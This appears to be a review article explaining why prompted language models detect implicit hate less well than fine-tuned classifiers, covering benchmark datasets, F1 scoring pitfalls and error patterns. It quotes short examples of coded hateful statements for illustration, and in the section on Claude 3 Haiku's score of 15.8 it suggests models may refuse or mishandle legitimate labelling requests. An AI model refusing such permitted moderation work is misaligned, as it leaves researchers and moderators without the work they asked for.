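# Why ChatGPT and other language models detect implicit hate poorly without fine-tuning

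## What implicit hate is and how its detection is tested

Implicit hate speech disparages a protected group, or a person for belonging to one, through coded or indirect language, without slurs or open attacks. Protected groups are those that hate speech rules usually name, such as people of a given race, religion, national origin, sex or sexual orientation. Social media companies use automatic filters against open abuse, but hate groups can evade filters that look for particular words by avoiding those words. Researchers have therefore tried to build detectors that classify posts by their meaning. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, many researchers have asked a general-purpose language model whether a post is hateful. On standard tests, these models have often done worse than much smaller models trained only for this task. Researchers dispute the size of the gap, its causes, and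 whether newer models have closed it.

### Explicit and implicit hate

*Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) opens with the example "We shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women." The sentence contains no offensive words, but most listeners will infer the unstated claim that women are less qualified. The harm lies in that inference, so a detector that checks only the words will miss it.

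*Understanding Abuse* (Waseem, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) compares the difference between explicit and implicit abuse to the linguistic distinction between denotation, the literal meaning of a term, and connotation, its social and cultural associations. Explicit abuse is unambiguous in its potential to be abusive, often because it contains a slur. Implicit abuse has an innocent or unclear literal meaning, with the abuse hidden by sarcasm or ambiguous terms. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025) gives "You are worthless and don't deserve to be here" as an example of explicit abuse and "Someone of your background must find this task challenging", which implies inferiority without stating it, as an example of implicit abuse.

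*Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) defines implicit hate as speech that uses coded or indirect language to disparage people for their race, gender, cultural identity or another protected characteristic. Most research on implicit hate now uses this definition. The paper divides such speech into six categories, some of which are broader than their names suggest.

White grievance presents the majority as the real victim of racism, as in "Black lives matter and white lives don't? Sounds racist". Incitement to violence includes direct encouragement, displays of in-group unity and power, and praise for known hate groups or ideologies, so a nostalgic line about Hitler counts even if it doesn't call for action. Inferiority language ranks one group below another, and can do so by praising the favoured group, as in a remark that the best places to live are, by no coincidence, majority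 white. Irony covers sarcasm, humour and satire that demean a group. Stereotypes and misinformation tie a group to crime, terrorism or other bad traits, and this category includes Holocaust denial. Threats and intimidation cover physical harm and also the loss of rights and opportunities, as in a demand to end all non-white immigration.

The categories can overlap. ElSherief and colleagues found that they cover 98.6% of the implicit hate in their sample. Of the 4,153 tweets they first sorted, 88% fell under grievance, incitement or stereotypes, and only 57 tweets were threats. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) instead sorts posts by what a reader needs in order to judge them: the surface wording, knowledge of a hidden reference, or missing context.

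### Two ways to build a detector

The older method is fine-tuning, or further training of a model's weights on labelled examples of the task. Researchers usually start with BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018, or its close relative RoBERTa. These models have already learned general patterns of English by predicting missing words in a large body of text. Researchers add an output that gives the probability that a post is hateful, then run labelled posts through the model in small batches. For each post, the training program computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. If the correct label is "hateful", an output of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1 and an output of 0.1 gives a penalty of about 2.3, so confident mistakes get the largest penalties. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty,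 and goes through the whole training set a few times.

ElSherief and colleagues trained classifiers on 60% of their posts, used 20% to choose settings and tested on the remaining 20%. Testing on held-out posts from the same dataset is called in-dataset testing. In *Label-aware Hard Negative Sampling Strategies with Momentum Contrastive Learning*, Kim, Jin and colleagues (2024) also ran cross-dataset tests, in which a classifier trained on one dataset labels posts from another.

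The newer method leaves the model's weights unchanged and describes the task in a prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, standardized the terms for these prompts. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction in ordinary language. A few-shot prompt adds solved examples, typically a few dozen in that paper. Work on hate speech uses far fewer. Wang and colleagues gave their prompted models five, and Kim and colleagues gave theirs one hateful post and one harmless post.

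Early models handled instructions badly when given no examples. Instruction tuning improved this by training a model on many tasks phrased as instructions so that it can follow new ones. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) grouped datasets by type of task, tuned a model called FLAN on all the groups but one, and tested it on the remaining group. FLAN's zero-shot answers beat GPT-3's on 20 of 25 datasets. The models people now use as chatbots have had this kind of training.

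*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) uses zero-shot prompts that combine a brief instruction to choose between "hate speech" and "no hate speech" with a definition that the researchers assemble from parts. One optional part adds that hate speech can also be implicit, in the form of indirect or coded language.

Prompting spares researchers the work of collecting thousands of labelled posts, but it puts the model at a disadvantage against a fine-tuned classifier. The classifier has learned from thousands of decisions made under the same guidelines as the test labels, whereas the prompted model has only a definition and perhaps a few examples. Sources disagree on how much this matters. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) reports that prompted models such as GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mixtral typically do worse than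 fine-tuned ones. A more recent survey, *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), cites research on hate speech and emotion detection in which few-shot prompting worked about as well as fine-tuning. The survey's claim is about hate speech in general, and implicit hate is harder to detect than the rest.

### The four test sets

Four English datasets recur in this research. ElSherief and colleagues built the best known, the Latent Hatred corpus, also called the Implicit Hate Corpus or IHC. They picked the three most-followed accounts from each of the eight largest ideological clusters of US hate groups, as listed by the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organisation, and collected about 4.7 million of their tweets, retweets and replies from 2015 to 2017. They kept tweets that contained at least one of the 25 words most characteristic of an ideology, then removed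 any that an existing classifier rated offensive or that contained a term from either of two lists of swearwords and hate terms. Crowd workers, who often did not fully agree, sorted the remaining tweets into 933 explicitly hateful, 4,909 implicitly hateful and 13,291 harmless ones.

The harmless tweets went through the same steps as the hateful ones, so they come from the same accounts and contain the same characteristic words. Both classes can include tweets about the border, for example, so topic alone does not separate them. If the harmless tweets had come from ordinary users, a classifier could have scored well just by picking out talk of race and immigration.

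For each implicitly hateful tweet, annotators also named the target and wrote an implied statement, a short sentence stating what the tweet conveys. Researchers use the corpus to test whether models can tell hateful tweets from harmless ones and whether they can identify the finer categories. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) runs both tests, one after the other.

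ElSherief and colleagues enlarged the corpus to even out its six categories. They added posts that a classifier had picked out as likely examples of the rare categories, along with posts from two other datasets, and had experts label them. This raised the number of implicitly hateful posts to 6,346. One of those datasets was the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), so a study that uses the enlarged corpus and SBIC as separate tests may count some posts twice.

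Sap and colleagues built SBIC from 44,671 posts on Reddit, Twitter and sites such as Gab and Stormfront, where white supremacists gather. Much of the Reddit material comes from forums for deliberately offensive jokes, and ElSherief and colleagues calculated that 31% of the posts in SBIC are questions that set up a mean joke. SBIC has no label for "hate". Annotators recorded whether a post could offend anyone, whether the writer meant to offend, which group it targeted and what it implied about that group. Researchers who want to test whether a model can tell hateful posts from harmless ones have to derive a label from these answers. If they use offensiveness alone, they will count personal insults as hate even when the insults are unrelated to any group.

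GPT-3 wrote all the statements in *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022). The researchers showed it sets of example sentences about one of 13 minority groups, either all benign or all subtly demeaning, and collected what it wrote next. This produced 274,186 statements, about half from each kind of prompt. A statement's label is the kind of prompt that produced it, a method that takes little work but is sometimes wrong. When annotators checked a sample of ordinary output, they agreed with the label for 95.2% of the statements from benign prompts but only 67.7% of those from demeaning prompts. For a small part of the dataset, the researchers also steered GPT-3 towards text that an existing classifier would misjudge. In the check of that output, annotators judged only 40.3% of the statements from demeaning prompts to be toxic. A separate set of 792 statements has ratings from people,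 so results on it deserve more trust.

Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) built the DynaHate dataset, described in *Learning from the Worst*, by having 20 trained annotators write entries meant to fool a RoBERTa model. They retrained the model on the results and repeated the process over four rounds, which produced 41,255 entries, 54% of them hateful. In the later rounds, annotators also made the smallest edit that would flip an entry's label, such as swapping "black people" for "the local council", so a classifier that relies on phrasing will get one of the two versions wrong.

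These datasets define "implicit" differently. Hartvigsen and colleagues count a statement as implicit if it contains no word from a profanity list, which makes 83.3% of DynaHate implicit. Vidgen and colleagues asked their annotators about meaning, and recorded 3,439 entries as "animosity", their term for implicit or subtle abuse. That is 23% of the hateful entries whose type they noted. The two percentages have different bases (the first is of all entries, the second of hateful ones), but most of the difference comes from the definitions. A sentence that calls a group vermin without swearing is implicit under the first definition, though it isn't subtle. The narrower definition picks out harder material, as the classifiers misclassified 46.4% of animosity entries, compared with 18.2% of entries containing threatening language. Of the four datasets, only Latent Hatred was built around indirect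 meaning, so results on it bear most directly on implicit hate.

### How researchers score a detector

Accuracy, the share of posts that a detector labels correctly, is a poor guide when one class is larger. In the first version of Latent Hatred about 69% of tweets are harmless, so a detector that never flags anything is right 69% of the time. Researchers therefore report other figures. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are labelled hateful. Recall is the share of posts labelled hateful that the detector flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. In terms of counts,

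F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of hateful posts flagged, FP the number of harmless posts flagged by mistake, and FN the number of hateful posts missed. Harmless posts that the detector correctly leaves alone appear nowhere in the formula.

Because of that omission, a detector with no skill can get an F1 of about 0.67 on a balanced test, the same as a detector with some skill. On a test of 1,000 posts, 500 of them hateful, a detector that answers "hateful" every time flags all 500 hateful posts and all 500 harmless ones. Its precision is 0.5, its recall is 1, and its F1 is 0.667. A detector that flags 300 of the hateful posts and only 100 of the harmless ones gets 700 posts right instead of 500. Its precision is 0.75 and its recall is 0.6, but its F1 is also 0.667.

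*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proved that a detector with no information maximises its expected F1 by flagging every post. Suppose it flags *c* posts at random in a test where *a* posts are hateful and the hateful share is *b*. On average it catches *cb* hateful posts, so its expected F1 is 2*cb*/(*a* + *c*), which rises with *c* whatever the value of *b*. The paper also showed that a detector with accurate probabilities gets its best F1 by flagging every post whose probability of being hateful is at least half of that best F1, so the cut-off never exceeds 0.5. F1 penalises free flagging only lightly, which matters for models that tend to over-flag.

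Macro-F1 offers some protection against rewarding a detector that labels every post "hateful". It averages the F1 scores for the "hateful" and "harmless" classes. Because the always-"hateful" detector finds no harmless posts, its F1 for "harmless" is 0 and its macro-F1 drops to 0.333, compared with 0.697 for the detector with real skill.

The score a model can get without any skill also depends on the share of hateful posts, which varies by dataset. The figures below are based on the published shares for each full dataset, but researchers often test on subsets with a different balance.

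| Dataset | Share labelled hateful | F1 of always answering "hateful" | Macro-F1 of the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Hatred, first version | 31% | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Latent Hatred, enlarged | 40% | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| SBIC (share labelled offensive) | 45% | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| ToxiGen | 50% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| DynaHate | 54% | 0.70 | 0.35 |

An F1 of 0.65 would thus be a respectable result on the first version of Latent Hatred, but on DynaHate it would be lower than the score for always answering "hateful". Published scores are hard to compare for this reason and because papers report different kinds of F1. Wang and colleagues give the F1 for the hateful class. Kim and colleagues chose their fine-tuned models by macro-F1, but did not specify which F1 they used when they tested prompted models on balanced samples of 1,000 posts. A score of 0.67 on those samples would be no better than always answering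 "hateful" if it is the F1 for the hateful class, but if it is macro-F1, it would mean that the model got roughly two posts in three right.

All four datasets contain far more hate than an ordinary feed. Sap and colleagues cite an estimate that less than 4% of online content is toxic. The skilled detector from the example above catches 60% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones. If 4% of posts were hateful, eight of every nine posts it flagged would be harmless.

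## Benchmark scores of prompted models and fine-tuned classifiers

The claim that prompted models detect implicit hate poorly is based mainly on benchmark results in which they score below fine-tuned classifiers on Latent Hatred. Most studies find a gap in this direction, but its size varies. Depending on the study, the prompted model scores at least ten points lower than the classifier, two points lower, or higher. Much of this variation comes from differences in test sets and scoring, so readers have to convert the figures before comparing them. Papers in this field usually multiply F1 by 100, so 0.689 appears as 68.9.

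### The 2021 baselines

ElSherief and colleagues published the first scores with the corpus. They trained several classifiers to separate implicitly hateful tweets from harmless ones and averaged the results over five runs. They also tested two existing detectors, HateSonar and Perspective API, without further training. HateSonar is an academic classifier for hateful and offensive language, and Perspective API is Google's commercial service for scoring toxic comments.

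| Detector | Trained on Latent Hatred | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateSonar | No | 43.8 | 54.6 |
| Perspective API | No | 55.2 | 63.7 |
| Linear classifier on short word sequences | Yes | 64.4 | 72.7 |
| BERT | Yes | 68.9 | 78.3 |
| BERT with augmented data | Yes | 70.4 | 77.5 |

For the last row, the researchers balanced the training data with paraphrases, which they made by machine-translating tweets into Russian and back.

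A detector that always answers "hateful" would get an F1 of about 53 on this test. HateSonar scores lower than that, and Perspective API scores only two points higher. Both were trained on explicit hate, which the corpus largely leaves out. HateSonar was at a further disadvantage because ElSherief and colleagues had used it to filter offensive tweets out of the corpus, so it was likely to miss the hateful tweets that remained. Neither detector is a general-purpose language model, so the 2021 results show that older filters detect implicit hate poorly but don't measure how well prompting works.

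The linear classifier's score matters more for judging prompted models. The classifier weighs words and short phrases and cannot infer what a tweet implies, yet it scores within 4.5 points of BERT. This is possible only because certain words, names and hashtags appear more often in the tweets that annotators labeled hateful. Any classifier trained on the corpus can learn these patterns, which are unavailable to a prompted model.

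Later fine-tuned models have scored only slightly higher. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* describes classifiers that researchers fine-tuned from much larger language models in 2025. On in-dataset tests, these classifiers beat the previous best macro-F1 by at most 1.1 points.

### Four prompted models in 2024

Kim and colleagues prompted OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, and the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3. All four models are now old, and Haiku and the smaller Llama were lightweight even in 2024. The researchers ran each model on balanced samples of 1,000 posts from Latent Hatred and SBIC, first with no examples in the prompt and then with one hateful and one harmless example picked at random from the training data.

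| Model | Latent Hatred, zero-shot | Latent Hatred, one example per class | SBIC, zero-shot | SBIC, one example per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 72.0 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 76.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 15.8 | 72.2 | 26.7 | 67.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.4 | 73.2 | 37.6 | 72.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.9 | 77.0 | 57.8 | 73.2 |

Kim and colleagues' fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa models reached a macro-F1 of about 77 to 81 on the full Latent Hatred test set and about 84 to 86 on SBIC. They concluded that training a small specialised model is still cheaper to run and more accurate.

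The advantage of fine-tuned classifiers on Latent Hatred depends heavily on whether the prompt includes examples. The four zero-shot scores average 49.8, about 28 points below the most basic fine-tuned BERT (77.5). With two examples in the prompt, the average is 74.4, about three points below BERT.

### Why the scores do not line up

The three-point gap is uncertain because the fine-tuned models labelled the whole test set, in which most posts are harmless, while the prompted models labelled a balanced sample. It is also unclear whether the prompted models' scores are F1 for the hateful class or macro-F1.

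In 2021, ElSherief and colleagues reported 72.1% precision, 66.0% recall and 78.3% accuracy for BERT. If *b* is the share of hateful tweets in the test, the hateful tweets BERT missed were 0.34*b* of all tweets. It raised 27.9 false alarms for every 72.1 correct flags, so its false alarms were 0.66*b* × 27.9/72.1, or about 0.255*b*. Its errors therefore add up to 0.595*b*. Its accuracy puts them at 21.7% of all tweets, so *b* must be about 36%. The same calculation for Perspective API also gives 36%, which confirms that the published precision and recall are for the hateful class.

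Out of 1,000 such tweets, BERT would catch 240 hateful ones, miss 124, wrongly flag 93 harmless ones and correctly leave 543 unflagged. These counts are enough to calculate its macro-F1 and to estimate its score on a balanced sample, assuming it would still catch 66% of hateful tweets and wrongly flag 15% of harmless ones.

| Score for the same BERT classifier | Natural mix (36% hateful) | Balanced sample (50% hateful) |
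|---|---|---|
| F1 for the hateful class | 68.9 | 73.1 |
| Macro-F1 | 76.1 | 75.5 |

The same classifier can thus score anywhere from 69 to 76, depending on the metric. The choice of metric also accounts for most of the difference between the 68.9 from 2021 and the 77.5 that Kim and colleagues got from BERT, so the two results are close to the same.

If the prompted scores are F1 for the hateful class, they should be compared with a score of about 73, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B, with two examples each, would be slightly ahead of the 2021 BERT. If they are macro-F1, they should be compared with scores in the high 70s, and most of the prompted models would be a few points behind. On a sample of 1,000 posts, an accuracy near 75% also has a 95% margin of error of about 2.7 points either way. Kim and colleagues drew the two examples at random, and another pair might have given different scores.

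The gap on SBIC is harder to attribute to class balance. RoBERTa's accuracy and macro-F1 on that test set are almost equal (85.7 and 85.4 in one run of experiments), as expected if the two classes are similar in size, so balancing the sample should change little. The best prompted score is 76.1, about nine points lower. However, researchers have to derive the "hateful" label on SBIC themselves, and the prompted models had at most two examples of how it was applied.

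Researchers also draw that line in different places. *HatePrototypes* (2025), a study of how fine-tuned models represent hate, lists 68.3% of its SBIC posts as hateful, compared with the 45% that ElSherief and colleagues counted. Always answering "hateful" would give an F1 of 81 on the 2025 version and 62 on ElSherief and colleagues' version. A detector with an F1 of 75 would therefore do better than that constant answer on their version but worse on the 2025 one.

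Differences in data preparation can affect scores even more. Nge, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation*, trained six kinds of classifier on tweets from Latent Hatred. Before they applied any special techniques, none reached a macro-F1 of 50. RoBERTa got 48.0, whereas Kim and colleagues got about 80 from the same type of model. gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters, which they also trained, got 48.3. They describe a dataset of 34,183 tweets, 8,188 of them implicitly hateful, which matches neither version of the corpus that ElSherief and colleagues described. A classifier that never flagged anything would be 76% accurate on that dataset, slightly more accurate than any of their six. These results probably reflect how they prepared the data or trained the models more than the difficulty of implicit hate.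 The 32-point difference between the two RoBERTa scores is several times the gap that Kim and colleagues found on Latent Hatred between fine-tuned models and models prompted with examples.

### What a score of 15.8 can mean

Claude 3 Haiku scored 15.8 zero-shot on Latent Hatred, while random guessing would have scored about 50. Even a complete failure to understand implicit hate is therefore unlikely to fully explain the model's score.

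If the figure is F1 for the hateful class, Haiku caught only 43 to 47 of the 500 hateful posts in the sample, assuming its flags were no worse than random ones. It must have answered "not hateful", or given no usable answer, for nearly everything else. If the figure is macro-F1, it is even stranger. On a balanced test, yes-or-no answers that are right at least half the time have a macro-F1 of at least 33.3, so Haiku would have had to be wrong more often than right. A model that only missed the hidden meanings would still be right at least half the time.

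Refusals could produce such a score. Companies train chat models to avoid hateful material, so a model may refuse to label a post. Wang and colleagues warn that models in their own system may refuse to respond to obviously malicious posts. Haiku may also have written a paragraph where the scoring program required a single word. Or it may have followed the instructions but answered "no" almost every time because it applied the word "hate" only to slurs and open attacks.

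Any of these explanations fits the jump to 72.2 better than a lack of knowledge does. A model cannot learn the codes and grievances of eight hate-group ideologies from two sample posts, but it can learn what form the answer should take, that labelling is a legitimate request, and that a post without slurs can count as hateful. Llama 3 8B improved similarly, from 37.4 to 73.2, while GPT-3.5 gained only three points because its zero-shot answers were already usable. Kim and colleagues published no count of refusals or unreadable answers and no precision or recall for these runs, so it is unclear from their paper which explanation is right. The low zero-shot scores show that a bare prompt can fail badly, but they are weak evidence about the models' knowledge.

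### Studies in which prompting matched or beat training

Some researchers have found that prompted models do as well as fine-tuned ones, or better. In *An Investigation of Large Language Models for Real-World Hate Speech Detection*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to answer "yes" or "no" to whether each comment was hate speech. Across four English datasets, GPT-3.5 and a fine-tuned RoBERTa model both had an F1 of 73, while a fine-tuned BERT had 55. On HateXplain, a collection of posts from Twitter and Gab, GPT-3.5 scored 82, RoBERTa 76 and BERT 66.

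The trained models in this comparison had a harder task than those in the studies above, because Guo and colleagues used existing models instead of training new ones for each dataset. BERT had been trained on HateXplain and RoBERTa on a separate dataset, so most of their results are cross-dataset tests, in which trained classifiers usually lose much of their lead. BERT's score of 66 on HateXplain is also about what a detector would get by answering "hateful" every time, since half of the sample was hateful. The comparison is fair for a moderator who has no labelled data and must choose between an off-the-shelf classifier and a prompt, but it provides little evidence about a classifier trained for the job.

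Guo and colleagues also state that their work centres on explicit hate, and *HatePrototypes* treats HateXplain, one of their datasets, as an explicit-hate benchmark. From HateXplain they kept posts labelled as hate or as normal and dropped the intermediate "offensive" class, which removed many of the borderline cases. They did not separate implicit from explicit posts in any dataset, so readers cannot get a score for implicit hate from their results. GPT-3.5 did much worse than RoBERTa on one of the four datasets, a collection of sexist tweets, with an F1 of 44 against RoBERTa's 67.

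Plaza-del-Arco, Nozza and Hovy (2023), in *Respectful or Toxic?*, made a comparison that was fairer to the trained side. They fine-tuned a separate RoBERTa model on each of eight datasets and tested it on held-out posts from the same dataset. Against it they set FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned Google model, with a zero-shot prompt to classify each text as "respectful" or "toxic". FLAN-T5 had the higher macro-F1 on three datasets:

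- HateXplain, 67.1 against 60.3
- the Gab Hate Corpus, 61.5 against 59.6
- MLMA, a set of tweets on which annotators agreed poorly, 54.4 against 47.5.

RoBERTa scored higher on the other five, by 4 to 12 points. Averaged over all eight, RoBERTa scored 69.8 and FLAN-T5 scored 66.7. These results support the claim that prompting can be competitive, but not that it is generally better.

FLAN-T5's instruction tuning had included toxic language detection, an advantage that most prompted models lack. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues attribute its strong results to this training. They also prompted mT0, another instruction-tuned model, which scored lower than RoBERTa on all eight datasets.

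Latent Hatred was not among the eight datasets, and Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues did not score implicit posts separately. ElSherief and colleagues counted how many of the hateful posts in earlier datasets contain a swearword, which gives a rough idea of how much of the hate is implicit. The share is 70% for one of the Twitter datasets in the comparison, 28% for the Gab Hate Corpus and 18% for another Twitter dataset, compared with 3% for Latent Hatred. FLAN-T5 trailed by 8 points on the first Twitter dataset, led by 2 on the Gab posts and trailed by 12 on the second Twitter dataset, so its results do not simply worsen as swearing becomes rarer. These figures are limited evidence, because hate without swearwords can still be quite open.

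DynaHate is the only dataset this study shares with the main implicit hate benchmarks. FLAN-T5 scored 58.1 on it and RoBERTa 61.8. Only a minority of DynaHate's hateful entries are subtle, so the 3.7-point gap is at best indirect evidence of how the two methods compare on implicit hate.

### Comparisons on the same posts

Two more recent studies tested prompted models and fine-tuned classifiers on the same posts from Latent Hatred, so differences between test sets don't affect the comparison. Both studies used models that companies have since replaced, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

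*Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* tests Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and a trained classifier on a held-back fifth of about 21,500 tweets, with the natural mix of roughly 38% hateful. The Gemini prompt asked "Is the following tweet considered hate speech?" and required a one-word answer, with no definition or examples. The classifier is a small neural network trained to classify tweets after an existing encoder has turned each one into a list of 768 numbers.

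The trained classifier scored only slightly higher than Gemini, with a macro-F1 of 72 against 70, and both had an F1 of 65 for the hateful class. The trained classifier was fairly weak, though, because the researchers trained only the small network and left the encoder unchanged. The fully fine-tuned BERT of 2021 had a macro-F1 of about 76 on a similar mix. Gemini, without training on the corpus, did about as well on the hateful class as the linear classifier from 2021, a much less capable word-based model that was trained on the corpus and had an F1 of 64.4. Gemini may have missed many implied meanings, or a high score may depend on familiarity with how the corpus was labelled, and the total score is not enough to tell which.

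The researchers also tested both systems on a harder task, sorting implicitly hateful tweets into the corpus's six categories. The trained classifier's macro-F1 was 51 and Gemini's was only 26, but the difference varied greatly by category.

| Category | Gemini 2.0 Flash, F1 | Trained classifier, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| White grievance | 60 | 61 |
| Inferiority language | 40 | 51 |
| Stereotypes and misinformation | 39 | 57 |
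| Irony | 24 | 56 |
| Threats and intimidation | 11 | 57 |
| Incitement to violence | 8 | 53 |

The prompt gave Gemini the names of the categories but not their definitions. Gemini scored lowest on incitement and threats, the two categories whose definitions in the corpus differ most from ordinary usage. Someone who knew only the names would be unlikely to label nostalgia for Hitler as "incitement", or a demand to end non-white immigration as "threatening". On white grievance, where the name describes the content well, Gemini matched the trained classifier. Much of the 25-point gap therefore probably reflects unfamiliarity with the labelling scheme. The low score for irony is harder to explain by the name alone. Some of it may come from allowing only one category per tweet, since an ironic tweet that repeats a stereotype could reasonably be labelled as either irony or stereotyping.

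In the same study, Gemini did better than the trained classifier on misogynous memes, with a macro-F1 of 86 against 79. However, Gemini received the picture itself, while the classifier received only the words in the meme and a one-sentence description of the picture.

Wang and colleagues compared five-shot prompting with classifiers fine-tuned on only 800 posts, half of them hateful, whereas the 2021 researchers had trained BERT on many thousands of tweets. On Latent Hatred, GPT-4 reached an F1 of 66.1 for the hateful class. HateBERT, a version of BERT with extra training on Reddit comments from banned communities, scored 63.4, and ConPrompt, a BERT model built for implicit hate, scored 58.5. AmpleHate, a 2025 design that links the target of a post to the words around it, scored 69.7. On SBIC, GPT-4 and AmpleHate were nearly level, at 76.0 and 75.6. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples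 per class therefore did not reliably beat GPT-4, and only the most specialised classifier scored higher on Latent Hatred.

None of these scores on Latent Hatred is high. One system in the comparison had an accuracy of 66.9% and an F1 of 74.0, which is possible only if at least 47% of the test posts were hateful. Labeling every post hateful would therefore have given an F1 of at least 64, just below GPT-4's F1. GPT-4's accuracy of 64.5% is better evidence that it could distinguish hateful posts from the others, though AmpleHate's accuracy was only two points higher.

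Llama 3 did much worse in this study, with an F1 of 52.6 and an accuracy of 55.9%, even though its prompt included five examples. Kim and colleagues got an F1 of 73.2 from the smaller Llama 3 with two examples, on similarly balanced posts from the same corpus. The gap of about 20 points between these two few-shot tests of one model family is larger than any trained classifier's lead over GPT-4 or Gemini in deciding whether a post was hateful.

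## False alarms, missed posts and unreliable confidence

Two models with the same F1 score may need opposite corrections, because one flags too many harmless posts and the other misses too many hateful ones. Prompted models have made both kinds of error on implicit hate, and the balance depends on the model and even on the format of the question. Their confidence scores have also been a poor guide to which answers are wrong, which makes it hard for platforms to send only the doubtful posts to human reviewers.

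### Errors in both directions

*Don't Go To Extremes* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) reported precision and recall separately for three models, all now old: GPT-3.5, the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, and Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from Mistral AI. The researchers removed posts with profanity and tested the models on 1,200 posts from Latent Hatred, 1,200 from SBIC and 260 from ToxiGen. Each set was half hateful and half harmless.

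Every prompt contained six labelled examples, split evenly between the classes, so these are few-shot results. The researchers used five prompt formats:

- a plain question, to be answered "Yes" or "No"
- a multiple-choice question, with "A: Yes" and "B: No"
- a fill-in sentence, "It is a [MASK] statement", to be completed with "hateful" or "neutral"
- chain-of-thought, with "Yes" or "No" followed by an explanation
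- a double task, with "Yes" or "No" followed by the person or group targeted.

In the chain-of-thought format the model gave its answer first, so the explanation could not have helped it reach that answer.

The table shows some of the results on Latent Hatred. The counts follow from the published precision and recall and are approximate.

| Model and format | Precision | Recall | Hateful posts caught, of 600 | Harmless posts flagged, of 600 |
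|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, plain question | 0.761 | 0.626 | 376 | 118 |
| GPT-3.5, chain-of-thought | 0.735 | 0.724 | 434 | 157 |
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.701 | 0.758 | 455 | 194 |
| Llama 2, chain-of-thought | 0.647 | 0.613 | 368 | 201 |
| Llama 2, fill-in | 0.595 | 0.926 | 555 | 377 |
| Mixtral, chain-of-thought | 0.616 | 0.812 | 487 | 304 |
| Mixtral, fill-in | 0.503 | 0.998 | 599 | 592 |

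With the fill-in format, Mixtral flagged all but about nine of the 1,200 posts. Its F1 of 0.669 is almost the same as a detector would get by always answering "hateful". Llama 2 also flagged too many posts, though the problem was milder. With the fill-in format, it flagged more than twice as many harmless posts as GPT-3.5 did with chain-of-thought, even though their F1 scores were nearly equal (0.725 and 0.729).

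GPT-3.5 leaned slightly the other way. In four of the five formats its precision was higher than its recall, so on the balanced test it flagged fewer than half of the posts. It missed about 224 hateful posts with the plain question and about 166 with chain-of-thought. Multiple choice cut the misses to about 145 but raised the false alarms from 118 to 194. Changing the format mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other, and no format was best for all three models.

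### Why harmless posts set off false alarms

Zhang and colleagues use the term "over-sensitivity" for the tendency to flag harmless posts, and they trace it to the mention of certain groups and topics. Their main example is a harmless news headline from Latent Hatred, "vandals target black women Maryland home". It names a group often targeted by hate and reports a crime without endorsing it.

ToxiGen contains few harmless sentences of this kind. One of its harmless examples, about the migration of Muslims in the 19th century, mentions a group but no sensitive topic. Another, about the relief of confiding in someone, mentions neither. On ToxiGen, GPT-3.5 flagged no harmless sentences in any format. Mixtral with the fill-in format flagged about 22% of them, compared with 99% on Latent Hatred. A researcher who tested only on ToxiGen would conclude that false alarms were a minor problem.

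This explanation fits the difference between datasets, but Zhang and colleagues reached it by reading examples. They did not count how many false alarms named a group, or remove the group from a post to see whether the answer changed. Their results show that the format of the question can matter more than the content of the post. On SBIC, Mixtral flagged every post when the question was multiple choice, including all 600 harmless ones, but with chain-of-thought it flagged only about 138 of those 600. On ToxiGen, the multiple-choice format had the opposite effect, and Mixtral caught only about 21 of 130 hateful sentences. Sensitive words cannot explain these differences between formats, because the posts were the same.

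Fine-tuned classifiers had already shown a similar weakness, known as identity-term bias. They learn word patterns from their training posts and may treat a group's name alone as evidence of hate. In 2021, ElSherief and colleagues examined the false positives of their BERT models and found that the models over-flagged tweets with words such as "Jew" and "Black", most often labeling them as stereotypes. The models also tended to label any talk of diversity as white grievance, and controversial topics such as war as incitement.

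Classifiers that platforms can use today still have this bias. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) re-tested several hate detectors on text written by language models. For text about gay people, Perspective API flagged 87 samples correctly and 508 wrongly, including one that began "Gay people are awesome".

Prompted models have not learned from the labels of a particular hate speech dataset, so any such bias must come from elsewhere. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, suggest an uneven mix of topics in the training text and safety training that penalises some themes too heavily as two possible sources. They did not test either source directly, but they measured which features of a comment go with false alarms.

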